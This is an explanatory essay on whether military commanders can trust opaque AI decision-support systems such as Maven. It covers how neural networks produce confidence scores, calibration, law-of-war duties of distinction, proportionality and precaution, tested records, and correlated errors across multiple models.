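# Opaque Military AI and Whether Commanders Can Trust Its Unexplained Recommendations

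## What military AI recommends and why its reasons are hidden

Opaque military AI is machine-learning software that gives commanders recommendations without reasons a person can check. It is usually part of a decision-support system, which gathers data and offers assessments, targets or plans that a person may accept or reject. A recommendation is any output a commander might act on. Armed forces already use such software to find targets and match weapons to them, and some are testing it for planning. People disagree about when a commander may act on its output without knowing what produced it.

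During an exercise in the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, moments after a program had scanned the same images for targets. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the program picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm the choice. They agreed, and the system sent a message to a wheeled rocket launcher.

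A staff officer might see a ranked list of possible targets. The top entry shows a picture of an object, the label "tank", a confidence score of 0.84 and the name of the launcher best placed to hit it. The screen doesn't show which parts of the picture produced the score or why this object ranks above the next.

### From data feed to fire order

In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name six functions of a decision-support system. It takes in all kinds of data, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to existing military systems.

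The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. Palantir is its main software integrator. Maven takes data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a figure of 179 distinct sources for one US command in 2024. Computer-vision models label objects in images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label.

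In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer describes the next steps. Staff compare the detection with three documents the commander has approved in advance: a list of the targets most worth hitting, the standards a target must meet, and an attack guidance matrix. Detections then go to Maven's Target Workbench, which holds them in order of priority. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once a person approves, the software sends the target and the fire order to the artillery's command system. Large language models, added later, answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and, according to a former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS, help them develop possible plans.

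This chain produces at least three kinds of output. A detection is a claim that a certain object is at a certain place. A target nomination is a proposal to attack that object, often with a specified weapon. A course of action is one of several possible military plans. A detection can be correct without justifying a nomination. The tank at Fort Liberty was labeled correctly, but nobody would fire a rocket at a decommissioned tank outside an exercise.

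These recommendations also differ in how well an officer can check them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and catches the error without needing to know how the model works. This works less well for radar images, which are hard to read by eye. With a nomination, the commander's own lists record some of the reasoning, but the label and perhaps the ranking come from a model.

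A course of action is much harder to check because it depends on what the enemy will do next, which footage cannot show. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to tossing a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that the odds are even, but the next toss remains just as uncertain. The paper also cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Opacity is therefore most serious for an officer when the output is a plan, and least serious when the raw evidence is easy to inspect.

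### How a neural network produces a score

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A small one might label patches of a satellite image as tank, truck or empty ground.

1. Software turns the patch into numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A patch 100 pixels square, in three colours, gives 30,000 numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_{30000}$.
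2. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant: $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$. If the sum is negative the unit outputs zero. Otherwise it outputs the sum.
3. The units of the next layer do the same to the outputs of the first, with weights of their own, and so on through the network.
4. The last layer yields one raw score per label, say 3 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for empty ground. A standard formula converts these into positive numbers that add up to one:

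$$p_{\text{tank}} = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.84$$

That is where the officer's 0.84 came from. No engineer chose the weights, which start as random numbers. During training, the network processes many pictures that people have labelled. After each batch, an algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight that way. After enough rounds, most of the network's labels are correct.

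An engineer with access can print every weight and repeat the arithmetic exactly, but could not tell from the numbers whether the network responded to the vehicle or to the ground around it. A simple design with 1,000 units in the first layer already has 30 million numbers, and no single weight stands for a gun barrel or a turret. A weight in the first layer multiplies the brightness of one pixel, and its effect spreads through every later layer to all three labels. The effect also changes from picture to picture, because a unit that outputs zero for one patch may be active for the next, so no weight makes a fixed contribution to "tank".

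A model is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the mismatch between the network's arithmetic and human reasoning. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, expects military systems to have all three. He thinks states will rightly classify how their targeting software works, and that few people outside the field could follow the technical details even if states released them.

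Explanation methods are techniques for producing information about why a model gave a certain output. They do little about secrecy, where the remedy is a security clearance or a contract clause. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) observes that a solution to secrecy may not even be welcome, but holds that explanations can address both lack of expertise and the mismatch.

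This seems right about expertise, but there is disagreement about the mismatch. Sullivan quotes a scholar who says such models are "not intelligible no matter how much knowledge we possess" of mathematics or computing. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a competent person lacks the time to examine so many connections, from systems that are opaque in principle, which nobody can understand. They put nearly all models trained on large datasets in both groups. They add that developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a trade-off in which explanations made to be easy to understand often obscure the true mechanism, while accurate ones remain too difficult for people to follow.

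An *explanation* is information given to a person about why a model produced an output, such as a highlight over the turret to show which part of an image raised the score for "tank". A *faithful explanation* identifies what actually drove the output. If the network had responded to track marks in the sand instead, the highlight over the turret would be plausible but unfaithful, and an officer could not tell from the screen. The danger is more direct with language models, which CSET warns can fabricate justifications for what they recommend. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, such as a rule that flags any vehicle longer than six metres, hotter than its surroundings and within two kilometres of the front. It needs no separate explanation, but a rule this simple would also flag many lorries.

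### Why a confidence score is not a reason

The 0.84 shows only how far the raw score for "tank" exceeded the others, so it cannot substitute for an explanation. An explanation would point to something in the world that the officer could check, such as a barrel or a heat source, but the same 0.84 can come from the turret in one picture and from the background in another. The formula also divides its whole total among the labels it was given. If the network is shown a combine harvester, the three numbers will still add up to one, quite possibly with most of the total on "tank".

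The score can be wrong as a probability, too. A model is calibrated if its scores match its rate of success:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

If analysts confirm 180 of 200 detections with scores of about 0.9, the scores are well calibrated. If they confirm only 120, the true rate is 60 percent and the display has badly overstated it. Even a highly accurate network can overstate its confidence. Doubling the raw scores in the example above, from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the labels in the same order, so the network gets just as many pictures right, but its confidence in "tank" rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

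Calibration also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson told Jon Bateman that Maven's models were poorly adapted to snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that the Americans had to gather new data and retrain them quickly. People noticed the problem in both cases, but Probasco and colleagues caution that operators cannot always see such a decline, and nothing in the formula makes the score fall when the images stop resembling the training data.

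An officer needs *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system more when it is right more often in the current conditions. An analyst shows calibrated trust by quickly accepting detections over desert, where the model has done well, but inspecting every one after a snowfall. Trust can be miscalibrated in two ways. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, as when an officer approves a strike on a "missile launcher" that the footage plainly shows to be a bus. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when a battery commander ignores a correct warning of incoming drones because the last two were false alarms.

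Real cases are harder to sort, because judging whether operators trusted a system too much or too little requires a count of how often it was right. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's history of Maven, repeats one officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That sounds like automation bias, but fast agreement was the correct response if the detections were good. Special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version. They later found some use for the models, and during one raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, so the operators' first reaction looks more like good sense than aversion.

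### Three answers

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a commander should do. Some hold that a commander may act on a recommendation only if it comes with an explanation, because the law of war calls for the commander's own judgement of the facts. Others think a tested record, meaning measured performance under stated conditions, is enough when those conditions match the ones at hand. A third group holds that a commander may act on an unexplained recommendation whenever delay would do more harm than error.

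Much of the disagreement is over four factual questions. The first is how models trained in simulation fail and whether testing would catch those failures. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only in part and that opacity limits evaluation further. If so, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. The second is whether explanation methods describe the model accurately. If they do not, a commander who insists on an explanation may get a false sense of having checked. The third is whether military personnel decide better with explanations than without them, since they can misread or ignore even an accurate one. The fourth is how much time explanations take, since they cannot help if nobody has time to read them. Manson reports, according to GZERO Media's (2026) summary,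 that the targeting process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

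## The case for requiring an explanation

The law of war requires a commander who orders an attack to judge that the target is military, that the attack will not do excessive harm to civilians, and that the staff have checked whatever they feasibly could. Those who would require an explanation argue that nobody can make these judgements from a conclusion alone, because a commander who sees only that a building ranks first on a list has no evidence to weigh.

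In his Lieber Institute article, Scott Sullivan makes this argument rule by rule. He accepts that targeting software may identify targets more accurately than people do. But he objects that the law sets standards for human judgement, and people who cannot interpret an output cannot assess it by those standards.

### One strike under three rules

Suppose a decision-support system flags a farmhouse as an enemy battalion's headquarters, with a score of 0.91. It proposes a guided bomb and estimates four civilian casualties. The commander can see a satellite image of the roof, but not how the system reached any of these conclusions.

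Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian property. A farmhouse becomes a lawful target only if the enemy is using it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a Red Cross submission to UN talks on autonomous weapons, contrasts such objects with tanks and warships, which are military by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike. The commander therefore needs to know what the system detected at the farmhouse and when, because a score of 0.91 could rest on strong or weak evidence. Military radio traffic from an hour ago would be good evidence. Vehicles that gathered there every night last week would be much weaker evidence, because a clinic or a grain store at harvest also attracts vehicles.

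People are harder to classify than buildings. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but according to the US naval commanders' handbook, which Sullivan quotes, international law doesn't define direct participation, and combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. If the system had flagged a man walking towards the farmhouse with a sack, the commander could hardly determine honestly that he was carrying ammunition without knowing what suggested it. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one (quoted in Wood, 2024, *Explainable AI in the military domain*). A score of 0.91 leaves some doubt without showing where it comes from. A second look would help if the picture is blurred, but not if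 the man's behaviour fits a farmer as well as a fighter.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For the farmhouse, the commander needs to know whether the estimate of four casualties is based on a family asleep there at two in the morning or on a daytime average. She also needs to know how much military advantage the system assigned to destroying the headquarters, which could matter a great deal if her troops attack at dawn but very little if the enemy battalion is already leaving.

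A system that ranks targets may have done some of this weighing already. In a very simple version, it would give each target a rank score of

$$R = V - \lambda C$$

where $V$ is military value, $C$ is expected civilian casualties, and $\lambda$ is the amount of military value that one casualty cancels. Let the farmhouse have $V = 10$ and $C = 4$, and an ammunition lorry on an empty road $V = 6$ and $C = 0$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the farmhouse scores 8 and comes first. If $\lambda$ is 2, it scores 2 and the lorry comes first. A commander who works down the list accepts somebody's value for $\lambda$ without having seen it. In a neural network there may be no such number to look up, because the trade-off is spread across the weights. Sullivan calls the result an unknown, and possibly unknowable, loss of control over the proportionality assessment.

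Sullivan also cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, which counts against the formula even if the screen displays $\lambda$ prominently. On proportionality, his argument therefore partly supports a different remedy: keeping the weighing out of the software. The commander would do the weighing herself and would need an explanation only of the identification and the casualty estimate.

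The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sullivan thinks this is difficult if the commander doesn't know what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it. His point is stronger than it first looks, because without that information she can't tell whether a second source is really a second source. Suppose the 0.91 is well calibrated, so that the odds are about 10 to 1 that the farmhouse is a headquarters. An intelligence officer then brings her a radio intercept of a kind that turns up five times as often at headquarters as at other buildings. If the intercept is independent of everything the system used, the odds become

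$$10 \times 5 = 50 \text{ to } 1$$

and the probability rises to 0.98. If the system had already counted the intercept, the odds are still 10 to 1. The commander has checked the recommendation against part of itself, and the chance of a mistake is about one in 11 when she believes it is one in 51.

She could avoid this problem by sending a drone to watch the house. If the drone films staff officers and aerials in the yard, she has verified the target and needs no explanation from the software. The precautions rule therefore supports requiring an explanation mainly where no independent check is feasible, as with a building that drones cannot reach or a pattern drawn from thousands of phone records.

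The commander needs the observations behind the target nomination, their times and sources, the assumptions in the casualty estimate, and some idea of which observations mattered most. She does not need to follow the network's arithmetic. Ordinary record-keeping can supply the times and sources. Only identifying which observations mattered most requires an explanation of the model itself, or an interpretable model in its place. An explanation is useful only if it accurately reflects how the model produced its recommendation.

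### Who answers for the strike

Suppose a commander approves a system's unexplained recommendation to bomb a farmhouse as an enemy headquarters, but there was no headquarters and the bomb kills a family. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who quit a technology job over her company's military work. When someone asks why a weapon killed a person, she says, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". O'Sullivan was talking about autonomous weapons, but the commander isn't in a much better position to answer. She can say that the system is usually right and that it ranked the farmhouse first. The developers can describe how they trained the model, and the lawyers can say that they approved it for use, but neither they nor the commander can give a reason for bombing this house.

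*Moral Machines*, an article in the Australian defence journal *The Forge*, argues that an inquiry into ordinary operations can usually trace an action to the person who gave the order, flew the aircraft or failed to send the right supplies, but that opaque systems make this harder. Someone is still responsible for the result, though, because the commander chose to rely on the system and can answer for that choice. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), affirms that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". If that holds for weapons that choose their own targets, it surely holds for advice that a person was free to reject.

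The main loss is that people can learn less from the mistake. An investigator could learn a good deal if the army had kept the exact version of the model, the data it received that night and a record of what the commander saw. An engineer could rerun the model without the vehicle movements and see whether the score fell sharply. But developers who retrain a model every few weeks may have discarded that version. Even a successful reconstruction would show only what drove the score, because the commander never formed a judgement of the evidence that anyone could examine.

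William Boothby, a retired senior lawyer of the Royal Air Force, raises the same difficulty in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He writes that human decision-makers also make mistakes, but that others can identify, understand and learn from those mistakes. With an AI process, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong soon enough, or at all. Sullivan is even more pessimistic about proportionality. He thinks outsiders cannot assess an opaque weighing while it happens and will find it only marginally easier afterwards.

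This part of the case supports a duty to keep records at least as strongly as a duty to explain. Good records would let investigators find the fault and prevent the next mistake. But they would not help the family in the farmhouse, so Sullivan wants the commander to understand the recommendation before she acts.

### What official texts require

In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme on explainable AI, which it called "essential" if troops were to understand and appropriately trust their machines. NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, made "Explainability and Traceability" one of its principles and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The alliance kept the principle when it revised the strategy in 2024 but, as Sullivan points out, set no goals for putting explainability into practice.

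Other texts focus on how developers build a system. The US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI include one called "traceable", which requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and requires methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, uses very similar language. It is not legally binding, and it doesn't mention explainability or interpretability. An auditor might learn from such documentation which satellite images the developers used and who labelled them, but the commander would still not know what the system had detected at the farmhouse.

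Sullivan suspects two causes for this retreat. Generative AI made it attractive to develop first and explain later, and many engineers believe that more accurate models are harder to explain. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum on AI also gives priority to speed.

According to Wood, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, includes explainability among the factors in developing and using such systems, though he thinks explanations help engineers more than soldiers. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the directive also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and under the law of war. But the directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it may not cover a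 program that only recommends a farmhouse as a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, and says this would require a new definition.

A new definition could come soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 wording is therefore a poor guide to what American commanders will have to follow.

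Explainability came close to being included in an agreed United Nations text on autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft required "understandable human-machine interfaces", training, testing and measures against automation bias, but not explainability. By July 2026 the draft had a paragraph that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described as imposing requirements of "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability". The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that it helps give effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks because users must be able to anticipate and limit what a weapon will do.

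Some delegations objected that these words were not agreed terms in the law of war. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told them on 3 September that he had kept the paragraph and added clarification. He had also softened another requirement, because ensuring that a system "can be understood" is easier than ensuring that someone understands it. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair summarised the result as a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair described understanding what the weapon will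 do, which an operator might learn from testing alone.

In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed the less strict "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus.

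Even a strict accord might not help the commander at the farmhouse, because a person approves the strike there. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Of these texts, only NATO's principle both names explainability and plainly covers software that only gives advice, and it is a policy commitment that no court enforces. The case for requiring an explanation therefore has to rest on the general law of targeting.

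### The legal reply

That law judges commanders' decisions by the facts as they appeared at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway as he retreated. He had expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but for the most part they did not. The judges accepted that the destruction looked unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged it necessary from the facts as they appeared to him. Modern statements of the standard are similar. Canada, for example, requires an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will bring a military advantage. On this view, a commander who follows a system with a strong record in testing may act reasonably even when the system turns out to be wrong.

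Still, Rendulic could tell the judges what he had believed about the enemy and why, and they could decide whether a sensible general would have believed it. The farmhouse commander can offer only the system's track record. She may have a defence if that counts as one of the facts available to her, but not if the law requires facts about this particular house. Sullivan's argument depends on the stricter reading, and the wording he quotes from the naval handbook, "all relevant available facts", doesn't settle which reading is correct.

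Another reply, from Boothby, is that commanders may assume the systems they receive are lawful because states review them. Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances". Boothby extends this argument to decision-support software and to explainability. The commander must still stay within any limits set by the review or by the concept of use, the document that sets out for units what a system is for. Chapa, writing on proportionality and AI, also puts much of the burden on military institutions, saying they should reduce a commander's uncertainty by improving the algorithm and by training her to recognise when it is likely to fail.

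The presumption makes sense for the system as a whole, because a battalion commander can't inspect a neural network and it would be unfair to punish her for a hidden defect that the state's own experts missed. But it does not extend to a particular recommendation, because the duties to verify the target and weigh the harm arise again with each attack. Presuming that a rifle is a lawful weapon does not help a soldier judge whether the man in his sights is a lawful target. Boothby himself claims that the commander can lawfully decide *to use the system*, and the reviewers who approved it finished their work months earlier and knew nothing about the farmhouse.

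A review can still help indirectly, because it rests on tests whose results are evidence. If the concept of use reports 95 correct headquarters nominations out of 100, a commander has some reason to believe the next one. But the system might have been right about 89 of 90 purpose-built compounds and only six of ten farmhouses. Its accuracy on farmhouses would then be 60 percent, and a commander who relied on the overall figure when the system nominated a farmhouse would be badly misled. She needs to know which kind of case she is in, and she could learn this from a more detailed record without any explanation of the model.

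Boothby is himself uneasy about relying on tests, because a system may reach right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, requiring a high level for most uses of force and perhaps complete confidence for nuclear weapons. He also says testers must have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, from hacking to a misread task, and must check whether the system reliably warns the operator when these things happen. It is hard to see how anyone could complete that list for a model whose workings nobody can follow.

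The presumption is weakest on proportionality. Testers can check how many of the buildings a system nominated were really headquarters, and sometimes how many civilians a strike harmed. But they have no correct answer for whether destroying one headquarters was worth four civilian casualties, so no record can show that a system judges proportionality well.

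## The case for relying on a tested record

Some people argue that for claims testers can check, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, a commander needs to know when the system is right but not why.

Suppose an artillery commander can choose between two detection programs. One highlights the parts of each image that raised its score, but nobody has measured how often it is right. The other gives only a label, but 980 of its last 1,000 "tank" labels in daylight over open desert were correct. If she is fighting in those conditions, she has better reason to believe the second program's next label. The highlights might show her that the first program responded to a turret, but not how often a shape like that turns out to be a water tank on a lorry. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, she would need a test to find out how often it helps her staff catch mistakes.

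### Predicting a system without understanding it

Wood, a philosopher, starts from simple weapons such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. He argues that soldiers can use such a missile lawfully without being able to explain its choices, if they know when it will work and when it won't. He limits this claim to weapons without AI. For opaque systems, he argues that operators can learn from training and tests how a system responds to particular conditions, without following its calculations. Nobody can predict what a drone will do inside an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what is in there, but an operator can know what it will do if it meets a dead end or a flooded passage.

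In his view, explanations mainly help the people who design systems and find faults in them. An engineer who discovers that a model responds to track marks can gather new pictures and retrain it, but a gunner can use only a one-line warning in the manual not to trust the label where lorries have left tracks.

Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out most of the subtle factors behind an output, but having one may persuade an army that anyone with general training can run the system. He worries that explainability will become a "check box" that replaces proper training. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units, and thinks explanations of the system are irrelevant. But he also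 quotes a judgement that the crew had too much confidence in the system's abilities, and a good test record can produce overconfidence as easily as an explanation can.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, wants operators to get to know an opaque system over a long time, as a handler gets to know a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind, and an animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs behave as they do. But the handler has watched this dog make mistakes and can often sense when it is about to make another. Wood would therefore bring operators in while developers are still training a model, have them study the data and try to trick the model, and keep them involved in repairs after each deployment. He also gives some weight to tests, arguing that people can reasonably call a system capable and reliable, however opaque it is, if it works as intended across a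 great many conditions.

Wood sets out several limits himself. Networked copies of a model can repeat an error across a whole force, while a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. An enemy can poison a model's training data or confuse it with electronic warfare. Handlers also get attached. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who, with tears in his eyes, brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together. He concedes in a footnote that familiarity with a pet doesn't by itself make the owner good at predicting its behavior.

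Decision support raises two more problems. A dog handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right, but a staff officer who nominates a building as a target may never learn what was inside, so she will get to know the system's habits but not its error rate. Retraining also in effect replaces the model she has got to know, which doesn't happen with a handler's dog. Wood's approach therefore suits detection best, since an analyst can check many labels a day against the images.

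People who favour tested records also ask why software should meet a standard that officers don't. Kovite, a military lawyer, reviews experiments in which people gave confident but false accounts of their own choices. Subjects who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but none of their explanations mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs and then had to justify the choice. When the researcher secretly swapped in the photograph they had rejected, they noticed only a quarter of the time.

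Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He gave sensible reasons, including the lack of confirmation from ground radars, but he also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut. She thinks the feeling probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did.

Armies trust officers by their results, but Kovite concludes that software should explain itself, because it could then be easier to correct than people are. Petrov's reasons were useful whether or not they drove his decision, since another officer could have checked them by calling the radar stations, while someone given only a score has nothing to check. Human opacity is a good argument against demanding a complete account of how a model works, but a poor one against asking for the model's evidence.

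### Agreement between models

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) propose a way to build trust without explanations. They expect the best military AI to suggest plans that look wrong to experienced commanders. As a precedent, they cite Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear, which his subordinate William Sherman thought reckless. They doubt that an AI's explanation of such a plan would help, because it might be comforting but untrue, and staff would have no time to verify it.

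One proposed way to check AI recommendations comes from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. Several AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would work on the same problem. The recommendation would go to the commander if their answers matched, and a person would investigate if they differed, much as gunners see where the first shells land and correct their aim.

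How much protection this gives depends on whether the systems fail on the same cases. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a headquarters, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all right}) = 0.9^3 = 0.729 \qquad P(\text{all wrong}) = 0.1^3 = 0.001$$

They are unanimous in 73 percent of cases, and the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is

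$$\frac{0.001}{0.729 + 0.001} \approx 0.0014$$

or 0.14 percent. A person has to look at the other 27 percent of cases.

Now suppose a shared flaw makes all three fail together in 5 percent of cases, perhaps because their developers never showed them a headquarters inside a school. Each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so its error rate $e$ in the remaining cases must satisfy

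$$0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.0526$$

If the models err independently in those remaining cases, then

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = 0.05 + 0.95e^3 \approx 0.0501$$

$$P(\text{all right}) = 0.95(1-e)^3 \approx 0.8078$$

$$\frac{0.0501}{0.8078 + 0.0501} \approx 0.058$$

A unanimous answer is now wrong 5.8 percent of the time, more than forty times as often as before. That is still lower than a single model's 10 percent error rate. But the commander would have no sign of the flaw, and the arrangement would look more trustworthy than before because the models would disagree in only 14 percent of cases instead of 27 percent.

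Software engineers met this problem long ago, when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. According to *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the central result of that research is that independently built components fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. An army that bought the best model from each of three suppliers might therefore get less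 independence than it expected.

The important number for Hill and Blair's scheme is how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Any three models from that pool would fail together at least as often. Chen also proves that the usual measure, the average correlation between two models' errors, does not determine this rate, so a buyer has to count joint failures directly.

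Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same questions to four models from different developers. All four gave the same wrong answer to only 0.4 percent of competition mathematics problems, because wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ. The figure was 3 percent for graduate science questions and 14.3 percent for a broad multiple-choice test. Agreement is weak evidence on a yes-or-no question about a headquarters, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

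Plans can differ in many more ways, which should help. But they rest on forecasts of what other people will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the now dated GPT-4o. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) found the same weakness in programs that try to tell AI-made images from real ones. It tested three families of these programs, and in one set of 474 AI-made images, at least three-quarters of the programs in every family missed the same 84. None of these tests used targeting data, so they don't measure the rate of shared failure in a military system, but they make it unsafe to assume that the rate is zero.

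When models share a flaw, the cause is often shared training. For example, models trained in the same simulator can all pick up its errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for asking a second model. In one set of results on hard science questions, 48 percent of the answers that a model repeated most consistently were wrong.

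The evidence supports Hill and Blair's decision to send disagreements to a person instead of settling them by vote. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent.

In the artillery comparison, though, two teams that work out a firing solution separately will catch each other's arithmetic mistakes but not a wrong grid reference that both were given. Their solutions will match, and the shells will land in the wrong place. Three AI systems that read the same faulty intelligence report have the same problem, even if their developers built them very differently. Commanders may not allow for this, because *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites experiments in which people often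 treated correlated signals as independent.

Requiring the systems to agree would also tend to filter out the plans Hill and Blair most want. Grant's plan was valuable partly because other good generals would not have proposed it. If one system found a plan like that and two others didn't, the disagreement would go to a person, who would then be in Sherman's position.

### What a record must contain

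A claim such as "98 percent accurate" means little without the test conditions. A usable record lists those conditions, including terrain, weather, sensor and any attempt at concealment, with the number of trials in each. It also gives the date and the exact software version, because results for one version may not hold for the next. It reports missed targets and false alarms separately.

The number of trials matters even when a system has made no mistakes. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95 percent confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

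$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

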